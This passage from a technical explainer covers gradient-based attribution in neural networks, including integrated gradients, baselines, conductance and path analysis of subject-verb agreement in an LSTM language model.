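| Both, with h_t free to follow c_t | 1.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 | 1.42 |
| c_t alone, with h_t free to follow | 1.1 × 1 | 1.10 |
| h_t alone | 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.32 |

The first line is the true derivative. The second counts the chain through both units twice, which adds 0.2, and the third omits the 0.12 that enters through the output gate. Differentiation software may return 0.9 or 1.1 for c_t, depending on whether it computes h_t from the recorded copy of c_t or computes c_t and h_t in a single operation. It's worth checking that the scores of a slice add up to gradient-times-input.

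Transformers have a similar problem because a residual stream carries signals around each layer. Melander and colleagues note that in ViT-B, an image transformer, scores for units inside one attention or feedforward layer don't add up to the total. Removing such a layer lowered performance by only about 10%, since most of the information went around it. Scoring only h_t in an LSTM similarly misses the signal that bypasses it through the cell state.

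Other designs need larger slices. A stack of recurrent layers carries forward the state of every layer, so the slice must include all of those states. A hybrid model also carries forward its attention cache, so the slice must include the cache too.

### The number of passes

For the first input of a sequence, the split produces H × T scores, compared with H^T chains. With 650 neurons and ten timesteps, that is 6,500 scores instead of 1.35 × 10^28 chain weights.

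The computing time depends on how many inputs we want to keep separate, because each of these needs its own forward pass of derivatives, while one backward pass serves them all. According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), running a function and its backward pass together takes at most four times as many operations as running the function alone. After an ordinary run of the network, the requirements are:

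| What we want | Forward passes of derivatives | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| The total for every input | 0 | 1 |
| Every neuron's share of one input | 1 | 1 |
| Every neuron's score, all inputs combined | 1 | 1 |
| Every pair of input and neuron | 1 per input | 1 |

The third row needs only one forward pass because, as *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains, such a pass can follow a change in many inputs at once, and here we scale all the inputs together. In a ReLU network without biases, we can skip this pass because the activations already give its result. Activation-times-gradient never needs the pass, which makes the method practical for large models. Melander and colleagues computed a version with normalised gradients on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, in about 0.72 seconds per 128-token input.

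The last row takes the most computation. We could also fill in the table with a backward pass from each neuron, but a slice of 650 neurons would then need 650 passes, compared with ten forward passes for ten inputs. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) also notes that backward passes must store intermediate results, while forward passes need only a constant factor of extra space. For a long sequence, a backward pass must store the activations of every timestep.

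Words usually enter a network as vectors of several hundred numbers, and treating each number as an input would require hundreds of forward passes per word. If one score per word is enough, a single pass per word can cover the whole vector. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) do this for regions of an image, changing all the pixels of a region slightly, in proportion to their values, and measuring how much each hidden neuron responds. This avoids computing a derivative for every pixel and neuron, which they suspect is slow because standard software mainly supports backward passes from a single output.

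### Two networks with the same scores

Like the totals from the backward pass, the neuron scores can't be separated into chains again, as two small networks show. Both networks have neurons A and B, no biases, inputs 2, 1 and 1, and output A_3 + B_3. All the connections that exist have weight 1. In the first network each neuron feeds only itself, and in the second each neuron feeds only the other:

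First network: A_t = ReLU(A_(t−1) + x_t), B_t = ReLU(B_(t−1) + x_t)

Second network: A_t = ReLU(B_(t−1) + x_t), B_t = ReLU(A_(t−1) + x_t)

In both networks, the states are (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the output is 8. All forward and backward derivatives equal 1. The first input therefore gives each neuron a score of 2 in every slice, and each later input gives each neuron a score of 1 in every slice it crosses. Activation-times-gradient is also the same in both networks.

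In the first network, the chains from x_1 are A_1, A_2, A_3 and B_1, B_2, B_3. In the second, they are A_1, B_2, A_3 and B_1, A_2, B_3. The networks share no chain from x_1 or x_2, though the last input goes directly to A_3 and B_3 in both. Since the scores are identical, no method can recover the chains from the scores alone. In a larger network with H neurons, there are H! wirings in which each neuron feeds exactly one neuron and receives from exactly one, and they all give this uniform map.

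The difference matters if we intervene on more than one neuron. Suppose we reset A_1 and B_2 to zero. In the first network, this blocks both chains from x_1, so x_1 loses all its influence. In the second network, A_1 and B_2 lie on the same chain, so x_1 keeps half its influence. Each neuron has a score of 2 in both networks, so we can't tell from the scores whether the two resets block the same chain.

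Scores within a single slice have no such overlap, so we can add them for any group of neurons. Melander and colleagues use this property in an image classifier to show which pixels influence the output through a group of channels that act together. For groups associated with violins, the displays highlighted shiny wood and hands, including in images of other objects.

It is harder to tell from scores per neuron what happens between slices. In the original example, the chains from A_1 to B_3 contribute only 2 for x_1, although the highest score moves from A_1 to B_3 and is 3.5 at both, as if A passed 3.5 to B. The chains from A_1 to A_3 contribute 1.5, those from B_1 to B_3 another 1.5, and those from B_1 to A_3 contribute −2. Following the highest scores also misses the heaviest chains. Both chains from A_1 to B_3 have weight 0.5, while those that stay in A or in B have weight 1.

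The scores can also hide cancellation, as they do in slice 2. Liu and colleagues measured this cancellation in their digit-recognition network. For every neuron in the first hidden layer, they divided the sum of absolute contributions by the size of the net contribution. The ratio was roughly three times as large for individual routes as for a split over the neurons of the next layer. The result was nearly the same in three networks trained from different random initial weights.

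Scoring connections instead of neurons preserves much more information and takes the same two passes. For x_1, the connection from A_1 to A_2 has a score of 3, and the connection from A_2 to A_3 has a score of 1. Multiplying these scores and dividing by A_2's score of 1.5 gives 2, which is exactly the contribution of the chain A_1, A_2, A_3. This works for any chain whose neurons all have nonzero scores, because a chain's weight is a product of local derivatives. This method needs up to H² scores per timestep instead of H. We can then compute the contribution of any given chain, but there are still far too many chains to go through them all.

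Like the chain weights, all of these scores apply to one input sequence. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) raises this as an objection to computing input-times-gradient through a hidden layer. Such a score might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, but not whether English surnames do the same elsewhere, or whether the Polish ones always do. In the two-neuron network, the score for one input also depends on the others. If x_1 is still 2 but x_2 and x_3 are zero, neuron A switches off at the last step, and B_1's score for x_1 changes from −0.5 to 1.5.

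## Integrated gradients: averaging over a line of inputs

The scores so far use derivatives only at the actual input, so they can miss anything that acts through a saturated neuron or gate. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output equals x as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so gradient-times-input gives x a score of zero even though the output is 1.

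Their method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over the integration line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by how far the input moved:

score of x_t = (x_t − x′_t) · average of ∂y/∂x_t over the inputs x′ + α(x − x′), as α goes from 0 to 1

The average is an integral over α, hence the name. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average derivative is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole output.

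The scores always satisfy completeness. As α grows from 0 to 1, each input x_t moves at the constant speed x_t − x′_t. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate Σ_t (x_t − x′_t) · ∂y/∂x_t. Integrating this rate over the line gives the total change in the output, y(x) − y(x′). Integrating each term separately gives the scores, so the scores sum to that change. The proof still holds for networks with ReLUs, despite their kinks, because it only needs a continuous output with a derivative almost everywhere on the line.

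### Two baselines for the two-neuron network

For the running example with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient-times-input: 3, 2 and 2. Scaling the inputs down scales every state by the same factor, so all the ReLUs stay active and the derivatives don't change along the line. Adding the bias of 1 on neuron A from the first section doesn't change the scores. The bias's share of 4.25 is what the network outputs when all inputs are zero, so the method doesn't distribute it among the inputs.

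The two methods can differ if we choose another baseline. Suppose we keep the first input and remove the other two, so that the line runs from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1). Neuron A's total at the last step is −0.5 + 1.5α, so A_3 is off for the first third of the line:

| Part of the line | A_3 | ∂y/∂x_2 | ∂y/∂x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | off | 1.5 | 1 |
| Remaining two thirds | on | 2 | 2 |
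| Average | | 1.83 | 1.67 |

Both inputs move by 1, so the averages are also the scores. They sum to 3.5, which equals the output's rise from 3.5 to 7. Using only the derivatives at the actual input would give scores of 2 and 2, and their sum would be 0.5 too high. The first input scores zero here because it doesn't move, even though it produces the entire baseline output.

### How many points the average needs

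In practice, we replace the integral with a sum over m points. At each point we run the network on an artificial input and do one backward pass, so the method takes about m times as long as gradient-times-input. Sundararajan and colleagues place the points at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1.

The tanh neuron from the first section, with input 2 and output 0.964, shows how large the error can be. With m = 1, the sum is gradient-times-input, 0.14. Ten points give 0.871, about 10% too low, and a hundred give 0.955, about 1% too low. The sum is too low because each point sits at the far end of its interval, where the slope is flatter. Placing the ten points in the middle of their intervals gives 0.9643, which is almost exact.

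Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and using more points if they don't. This check can't detect errors in individual scores that cancel out.

They needed 100 to 1,000 points for an LSTM-based translation system, which they put down to the network being highly non-linear. Their baseline set all the English word vectors to zero but kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence. The scores matched intuition, with the German "morgen" mostly attributed to "morning", but this was an illustration with no ground truth for comparison.

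### Averaging the chains

At each point on the integration line, the derivative is a sum of chain weights. An average of sums is the sum of the averages, so the score still splits by chain:

score of x_t = (x_t − x′_t) · sum, over all chains from x_t, of the chain's average weight

For x_2 and the baseline (2, 0, 0), the four chains are:

| Chain from x_2 | Weight, first third | Weight, rest of the line | Average |
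|---|---|---|---|
| A_2, then A_3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A_2, then B_3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B_2, then A_3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| B_2, then B_3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averages sum to 1.83, as before.

The backward pass has to run separately at every point on the line, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Averaging each local derivative over the line first and then multiplying the averages along the chains would take only one backward pass, but it can give the wrong weights. Suppose a chain passes through two ReLUs, each active on half of the line. Each has an average slope of 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25 whichever halves they are active on. If they are active on different halves, a change can't pass through both at any point, and the chain's true average weight is 0. If they are active on the same half, the true average is 0.5.

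After averaging, we also can't use the shortcut from the previous section, which reconstructed any chain's contribution from the scores of its connections and neurons. The shortcut works only at individual points on the line, so to recover the chains we would have to store a separate set of connection scores for every point. The LSTM experiment in the next section therefore averages whole chain weights.

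### A product of gates

Suppose a signal s passes through T gates, giving the output y = s × g_1 × … × g_T, and s and the gates are all treated as inputs. The derivative of y with respect to any factor is the product of the others. Gradient-times-input multiplies this derivative by the factor's own value, so each of the T + 1 factors gets a score of y, and the scores sum to (T + 1)y.

With integrated gradients and a baseline of zero for every factor, the derivative with respect to each factor at point α is α^T times its value at the actual input. The average of α^T over the line is 1/(T + 1), so every factor receives y/(T + 1) and the scores sum to y. If only s starts from zero and the gates keep their actual values, s receives all of y.

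Take s = 10 and two gates of 0.5 and 0.8, so that y = 4:

| Method | Baseline (s, g_1, g_2) | Score of s | Score of g_1 | Score of g_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0, 0) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0.5, 0.8) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 1, 1) | 6.83 | −2.17 | −0.67 | 4 |

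In the last row the gates start fully open, and their scores are negative because closing them reduced the output. All three baselines satisfy completeness, so we can't use completeness to choose among them. Layer-wise relevance propagation, covered in a later section, handles such products by a fixed rule.

Averaging also has to come last, after multiplying the gates. Along the line from zero, each gate's average value is half its actual value. Multiplying these averages gives the chain from s a weight of 0.1, whereas the true average is 0.133. With ten gates, the product of the averages is too small by a factor of 93.

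The baseline matters more for longer sequences. With 100 gates, s gets 1/101 of the output if all the factors start from zero, and all of it if only s starts from zero. The all-zero line also becomes harder to integrate. The product stays tiny until every factor is close to its final value, so half of the output appears in the last 0.7% of the line. With ten points placed as above, the scores sum to 10.1 times the output. A hundred points give 1.59 times the output, and a thousand give 1.05 times. This may partly explain why the LSTM translator needed so many points. If the points were placed in the middle of their intervals, about 90 would be enough to bring the error down to 5%.

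An LSTM computes its gates from its inputs and state, so a baseline sets them only indirectly. If the inputs and the state are all zero and there are no biases, each gate is at 0.5. Suppose that every forget gate is at 0.99 on the actual sequence and, for simplicity, that the gates move from 0.5 to 0.99 in a straight line while the signal s grows from zero. The signal's share of the output is then 75% after one timestep, 18% after ten and 2% after a hundred. The rest goes to whatever moved the gates, such as the words the network read in the meantime. A word the network remembered almost perfectly can therefore get almost no credit, because the baseline is a sequence on which the network would have forgotten it.

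Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero. For text they use zero vectors. No word has such a vector, but they observe that training tends to give unimportant words small ones. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that an input equal to its baseline scores zero, so with a black baseline, the black pixels in a picture of a blackbird get no credit. Similarly, a sensor reading of zero scores zero against a zero baseline, even if the network relied on the reading being zero. Some researchers average over several baselines to avoid this problem.

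### Why a straight line

Any path from the baseline to the input, straight or not, gives scores that satisfy completeness. In the gate product, we could raise the factors from zero one at a time. The output would stay at zero until we raised the last factor, so that factor would get all of y. Similarly, we could add the words of a sequence one at a time, and the scores would depend on the order.

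Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line partly by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and both have the same value and baseline, they should get the same score. They also claim that only methods based on such lines satisfy completeness and a few other requirements, citing a theorem about sharing a project's cost among its users.

Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem doesn't carry over to networks. It assumes that the cost never falls when someone asks for more, whereas a network's output can fall when an input rises. A line that doubles back is a counterexample to the precise claim. They restored the result by also requiring that no input receive a negative score if moving inputs towards their actual values never lowers the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution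 Method*, later gave four sets of requirements that single out integrated gradients among attribution methods of a certain class. None of these results determines the baseline, so the choice between rows in the gate table remains open.

### Conductance

Conductance applies the previous section's split over neurons to integrated gradients. It splits the derivative at every point on the line and then averages:

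score of unit j for input x_t = (x_t − x′_t) · average of (∂y/∂h_j · ∂h_j/∂x_t) over the line

Adding these scores over a slice gives the input's integrated gradient. In the example with baseline (2, 0, 0), the derivative of y on the first third of the line is 0.5 with respect to A_2 and 1 with respect to B_2. On the rest of the line, these derivatives are 1.5 and 0.5. The second input feeds both neurons with weight 1, so A_2's score is 1.17 and B_2's is 0.67, which sum to x_2's score of 1.83.

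Dhamdhere and colleagues used conductance to find the filters that mattered most in an image classifier. On average, removing 3.7 of them was enough to change its prediction. They could test only 100 images because their way of computing conductance was slow.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a faster way. If we want one score per neuron for all inputs together, we sum the formula over the inputs. The sum contains each input's speed multiplied by its effect on the neuron, and by the chain rule this is the neuron's own speed. So we can use the neuron's own values along the line:

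score of unit j = sum over the points of (∂y/∂h_j at that point) × (change in h_j since the previous point)

Conductance is therefore integrated gradients with the hidden neurons as inputs, except that the neurons follow their own path, which may bend even though the inputs move in a straight line. In the example, A_3 stays at 0 for the first third of the line and then rises to 1, while B_3 rises steadily from 3.5 to 6. Lundstrom and colleagues add that a hidden neuron may rise and then fall, so paths that double back have a practical use, although the original uniqueness argument did not cover them.

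The faster formula needs only an ordinary run of the network and one backward pass per point. Shrikumar and colleagues tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits by resetting a tenth of the neurons in a layer to their baseline values and comparing the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Going from 10 to 100 points nearly doubled the run time, from 564 to 1,083 seconds, and left the average error in the first layer at about 458. The remaining error therefore had little to do with the number of points. Completeness guarantees that the scores sum to the change in output only when all the neurons in a layer are reset.

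Lundstrom and colleagues also note that the formula extends to a sequence of neurons in several layers. Choosing one neuron at every timestep gives the score of a single chain. They tested a split by neuron and image region on a photograph of two traffic lights. After they removed the 1% of neurons in one layer that scored highest for the region around the right-hand light, the classifier's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the scores moved to the left-hand light. When they chose neurons by their scores for the whole image, the confidence fell to 0.939 and the scores scattered. The neurons chosen for the region seemed to be specific to it, at least in this picture.

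### Contribution decomposition

Melander and colleagues arrange the methods in a ladder, according to how much of the network they treat as linear along the line. Integrated gradients is at the top because it treats none of it as linear. Below it come activation-times-gradient and then the hidden-layer version of gradient-times-input, whose assumptions the previous section described. Two small networks with one hidden neuron h, an input of 2 and a baseline of 0 show how the results can differ:

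| Network | Integrated gradients | Activation-times-gradient | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = x², y = h² | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| h = tanh(x), y = tanh(h) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Integrated gradients gives the neuron a score exactly equal to the output in both networks. Each further assumption doubles the score in the first network, because of the multiplications, and lowers it in the second, because of saturation.

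Their own method, contribution decomposition (CODEC), looks for groups of neurons that affect the output together. It computes every hidden neuron's contribution to a chosen output for many different inputs, normally using integrated gradients with ten points. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, this step took 293 milliseconds per image, compared with 93 milliseconds for a version of activation-times-gradient. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then learns to rebuild each set of contributions from a small number of recurring patterns, called modes.

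Modes learned from contributions gave better control over the classifier than modes learned from activations. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels most prominent in its two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on the other classes.

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to a three-layer model of the retina, which predicts how ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, respond to natural scenes. The model's hidden units resemble real interneurons, although earlier researchers fitted the model without using interneuron recordings. Different modes drove the ganglion cells at different times. When several modes were active at once, the pattern of light a cell was most sensitive to depended on the combination, and ranged from the familiar centre and surround to oriented stripes. The researchers offer these results about the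 model as hypotheses to test on real retinas.

CODEC is presented as a method for any trained feedforward network. An unrolled recurrent network is feedforward in form, so the calculation of contributions carries over, but summing them would need care. In an image network, CODEC sums a channel's contributions over all positions in the image. The natural equivalent in a recurrent network would be to sum a neuron's contributions over all timesteps. Positions within one layer don't feed each other, but earlier timesteps feed later ones, so this sum would count some chains more than once, as a sum over several slices does.

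### Time series and recurrent models

Researchers now routinely use integrated gradients on recurrent models of time series. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) applies the method to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, that estimates Singapore's current GDP growth. The researchers refit the model as new data arrive, so they can track each economic indicator's role over time.

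Zero is often a poor baseline for such data. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) instead uses each variable's mean over the input window, with 32 points on the line. When in use, the paper's forecasting model rounds its gates to fully open or fully shut, and no gradient can pass through a rounded gate. The paper therefore computes the scores on a version with soft gates, so they describe a closely related model rather than the deployed one.

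*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) raises a more general objection. Moving from zero to the actual input scales the whole series up together, so its shape never changes. The average therefore leaves out cases where one part of the series loses its usual relation to another. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data. The method, also called TIMING, keeps randomly chosen segments at their actual values while the rest moves up from zero. Each reading's score is averaged over the cases in which that reading moves. TIMING chooses new segments at random at each point on the line, so it needs no more passes than ordinary integrated gradients, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

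Jang and colleagues tested integrated gradients and TIMING mainly on single-layer GRUs, including one that predicts deaths from hospital records. Earlier tests removed the highest-scoring readings all at once and measured the change in the prediction. If some of those readings push the prediction up and others push it down, the changes cancel and the scores look worthless. They instead removed the readings one at a time and added up the absolute changes. After 50 removals, the total was 0.342 for integrated gradients and 0.366 for TIMING.

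That gap is only about as large as the standard error of either number. It almost disappears, at 0.172 against 0.177, when the removed readings are replaced with averages instead of zeros. TIMING's advantage is large on another dataset, Boiler, where it scored 1.578 against 0.752 for integrated gradients. But its settings don't transfer automatically. According to *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, the default segments, tuned for 48 timesteps, saturate a window of 96.

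*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) objects to gradients themselves. In a simplified version of its example, the second reading, x_2, always equals the first, x_1, and the model outputs x_2 + (x_2 − x_1). On real data x_2 − x_1 is always zero, so the model behaves as if it used only x_2. But with both readings at 1 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x_1 a score of −1 and x_2 a score of 2. The paper counts any non-zero score for x_1 as an error, and all four gradient-based methods it tested made this error.

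A score of zero for x_1 is reasonable if the scores are only meant to show which readings the forecasts depend on in practice. If they are meant to trace influence through the network, −1 is correct, because the connection from x_1 exists and would change the output as soon as the two readings differed.

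## Listing the chains of a trained language model

In 2020, Lu and colleagues listed every chain from one word to a later prediction in a trained LSTM and averaged each chain's weight along an integration line. They could do this because their sentences were short and they treated whole gates, rather than single neurons, as nodes.

### Agreement between subject and verb

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained the network to predict the next word in English Wikipedia text. It has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and two LSTM layers of 650 cells each. At every timestep, the second layer takes the first layer's hidden state as input.

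The language model wasn't explicitly trained on grammar, but predicting words well includes predicting verb forms. Gulordava and colleagues tested this by giving such networks the start of a sentence and comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural verb. Their English LSTMs favoured the correct form in 81% of real sentences and 74% of grammatical nonsense sentences, where meaning is no help.

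Lu and colleagues reused simpler sentences that Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues wrote for the same network in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). In the simplest type, the verb directly follows the subject, as in "the boy greets the guy". Another type puts a prepositional phrase between them ("the boy near the car greets the guy"), and a longer one adds an adverb ("the boy near the car kindly greets the guy"). If the noun in the prepositional phrase differs in number from the subject, as in "the boys near the car", linguists call it an attractor, because it can pull the verb towards the wrong form.

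### Isolating the subject's number

In this experiment, the output y is the network's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one, taken just before the verb. After "the boy near the car", y is the score of "greets" minus the score of "greet".

A baseline of zero for the word "boy" would remove its number, but also the fact that it is a noun and refers to a person. Lu and colleagues wanted to remove only the number, so they used the midpoint between the vectors for "boy" and "boys" and left the rest of the sentence alone. The input then differs from its baseline by

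boy − (boy + boys)/2 = (boy − boys)/2

The part the two vectors share cancels, leaving half their difference. By completeness, the chain scores add up to the change in y when the subject goes from number-neutral to singular or plural. This total was positive for essentially every subject tested.

### Counting the chains

Lu and colleagues represented the network as a graph at two levels of detail. At the gate level, each node is a whole vector, such as one layer's forget gate or cell state at one timestep. At the neuron level, each node is a single number in one of these vectors.

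A signal that enters an LSTM layer has four gate-level routes to that layer's hidden state. Three go through the cell state, which the signal can enter through the candidate, the input gate or the forget gate. The fourth goes directly through the output gate. Two layers therefore give 4 × 4 = 16 chains. If the verb comes right after the subject, these are the only chains, because the network predicts the verb at the timestep where it reads the subject.

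With more words in between, the chains also spread over time. If n chains reach a layer's gates at some timestep, 3n new chains enter its cell state and join those already there. The hidden state receives all the chains in the cell state, plus another n through the output gate. Applying this rule to both layers gives 152 chains with one word in between, 6,946 with three and 41,561 with four. Ten words in between would give about 1.1 billion.

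These lists are complete only at the gate level. The local derivative from one 650-number vector to another is a matrix, and multiplying these matrices along a chain sums over all the neurons in the intermediate vectors. The lists therefore don't show when positive and negative routes through different neurons cancel within one gate-level chain.

### The primary chain

One chain, which Lu and colleagues call the primary path, carried the most positive attribution in every type of sentence. At the subject's timestep, it goes through the first layer's candidate, cell state and hidden state, and then through the second layer's candidate into the second layer's cell state. It stays in that cell state until just before the verb, then leaves through the hidden state.

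A chain of this kind loses little strength as long as the forget gate stays open. Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates of two second-layer cells that carry grammatical number, and found that the forget gate stayed open between subject and verb while the input gate mostly blocked new information. They traced part of this control to another cell, unit 1150, which is active from the subject to the verb and has unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates and negative ones to the input gates.

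For each sentence, Lu and colleagues divided the primary chain's attribution by the total for all positive chains and then averaged the results:

| Words between subject and verb | Chains | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

They suggest that plural subjects have smaller shares because plural verb forms are more common in English, so the network already tends to predict them and needs a weaker signal to do so.

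They then repeated the analysis starting from the noun in the prepositional phrase. Its influence followed the same kind of route but was weaker. Its total attribution to the correct verb was positive in 82% to 95% of sentences when it matched the subject in number, compared with 6% to 32% when it was an attractor. Attractors therefore added an opposing influence along a parallel chain rather than weakening the subject's own.

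### Units 125 and 337

Within the cell state, tracing chains through single neurons takes little computation. Each cell connects directly only to its own copy at the next timestep, so a chain that stays in the cell state can't switch cells. Lu and colleagues split the cell-state stretch of the primary chain into 650 parts, one for each cell in the second layer. Units 125 and 337 consistently had the largest attribution.

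The first layer also has 650 cells, and each connects to every candidate in the second layer, so the primary chain contains 650 × 650 = 422,500 routes through pairs of cells. The rest of the chain was not split, so each of the 650 parts is still a sum over 650 of these routes.

Lakretz and colleagues had already found the same two cells by ablation, setting each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn. They number the second layer's units from 651, so their units 776 and 988 are units 125 and 337 counting from zero. Lu and colleagues list the pairs the other way round. In sentences with a prepositional phrase and an attractor, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy for plural subjects from 92% to 48%, and removing unit 988 lowered it for singular subjects from 87% to 54%. No other unit's removal consistently lowered accuracy to about chance in such sentences.

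The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that these cells matter, but the studies differ on what the cells do. In the ablation study, one cell mattered only for plural subjects and the other only for singular ones, whereas Lu and colleagues found that both cells were influential for both kinds of subject. Lu and colleagues suggest that zero may not be a neutral value for these cells, so setting a cell to zero could itself push the network towards singular or plural.

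They also disagree about the simplest sentences. Lu and colleagues claim that the same two cells are the only important ones in these sentences too. Lakretz and colleagues found that removing any one cell did not hurt accuracy on them. They identified ten other cells that hold the number of the most recent noun, and removing all ten hurt accuracy significantly more than removing ten random cells. Perhaps the results differ because Lu and colleagues looked for important cells only along the primary chain. More than half of the positive attribution in these sentences runs along other chains, and the ten cells may act there.

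### Keeping one chain and cutting it

Attribution scores can't show on their own whether a chain is enough to produce the right verb. Lu and colleagues tested this by letting the network compute only selected candidates and gates normally, and fixing all the others at their average values. (A gate fixed at zero would have blocked the signal altogether.) In the two-noun sentences without an adverb, the network chose the correct verb this often:

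| What still works | Both nouns singular | Singular subject, plural attractor | Plural subject, singular attractor | Both nouns plural | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Only the subject's primary chain | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Everything except that chain | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Everything except the other noun's primary chain | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

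Removing the subject's chain lowers accuracy with attractors to well below the 0.5 that guessing would give, as we would expect if the network now matches the verb to the nearer noun. Removing the other noun's chain raises it to over 0.9 and brings overall accuracy above the intact network's 0.87. That 0.87 is somewhat puzzling, since Lakretz and colleagues' figures for the same four conditions average 0.94.

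The "everything except that chain" test also removes other chains, because Lu and colleagues cut the chain by fixing two nodes, the candidates in both layers at the subject's timestep. By the counting rule above, 2,152 of the 6,946 chains pass through at least one of these nodes, so the drop to 0.51 reflects the loss of nearly a third of the chains. Keeping only these two nodes active leaves exactly one gate-level chain, so the 0.70 is the cleaner result.

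The fixed gates still help the primary chain. All sentences of a type have the subject and verb in the same positions. If the averages were taken separately for each position, as the notation suggests, the forget gates stayed open at the right times without the network having to locate the verb. The test therefore shows that the primary chain can carry the subject's number, but not that the network can control the chain correctly in an unfamiliar sentence.

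### Is agreement concentrated in one chain?

Lu and colleagues conclude that the network handles number agreement mostly through the primary chain and that the other chains contribute little. They point out that even 3% is a large share among more than 40,000 chains. An equal share would be about 0.0024%, so the primary chain has more than a thousand times that.

But the other chains carry 97% of the positive attribution in that case. That attribution could be insignificant on balance only if negative chains cancel nearly all of it, which we can't determine from a share of the positive total. In the two-neuron example, the chain A_1, A_2, A_3 carries a third of the positive weight for the first input but two thirds of the net derivative.

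The primary chain was also less dominant for plural subjects than its top rank suggests. Lu and colleagues estimated how often it scored higher than a randomly chosen chain on a random sentence. It practically always did for singular subjects, but for plural subjects with a prepositional phrase it did so 91% or 92% of the time. If it had ranked first among the 6,946 chains in every sentence, it would have scored higher in almost every comparison, so many other chains must have outscored it in some plural sentences.

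The compression test supports concentration better than the shares do. In the longest sentences, keeping only the primary chain gave a mean accuracy of 0.69, almost the same as in the shorter ones, although the chain's share had fallen. But the full network was more accurate on the longest sentences than on the shorter ones, at 0.96, so the primary chain alone achieved a smaller part of the full network's improvement over guessing (0.5): 41%, compared with 54% in the shorter sentences. It is the most important single chain in both, but much of the network's accuracy depends on other chains.

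Lu and colleagues expect the concentration to weaken as the distance between subject and verb grows. They speculate that for long enough gaps no chain will stand out, and that the network will rely mostly on rough heuristics. They tested gaps of at most four words, and testing much longer ones by the same method would soon have required listing billions of chains.

Other sentence structures may work differently. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the circuit around the two number cells can't handle several nested agreements. While it holds the number of the outer subject, the inner verb depends on cells that track the number of the nearest noun. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that pretrained language models use two mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence. The single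 primary chain is therefore best regarded as a finding about short sentences of a few fixed types.

### From chains to patterns in BERT

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach to BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once and predicts missing words. BERT has too many chains to list because each layer can pass information from any word position to any other. The chains multiply from layer to layer much as they do from timestep to timestep in a recurrent network.

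*Abstracting Influence Paths for Explaining (Contextualization of) BERT Models* (2020), an earlier version of the work, introduced the main idea of scoring sets of chains. Each set is defined by a pattern, a sequence of nodes that may leave gaps, and contains every chain that visits those nodes in order. The pattern with only the input and the output covers all chains between them, and its score is the input's whole attribution. Adding a node narrows the set, and a pattern with no gaps is a single chain.

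We score a pattern by multiplying the derivatives between its neighbouring nodes and averaging the product along the integration line. Each derivative already sums over all the chains between its two nodes, so we don't need to list them.

The researchers search for a strong chain by guided refinement. They start with the input and output, try each candidate node in a layer, keep the one that gives the highest-scoring pattern, and move to the next layer. The number of patterns to score therefore grows with the number of nodes rather than the number of chains.

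In each layer of BERT, a chain can pass through either an attention head or a skip connection. An attention head moves information between word positions, while a skip connection carries a position's vector past the attention heads, so the information stays at that position.

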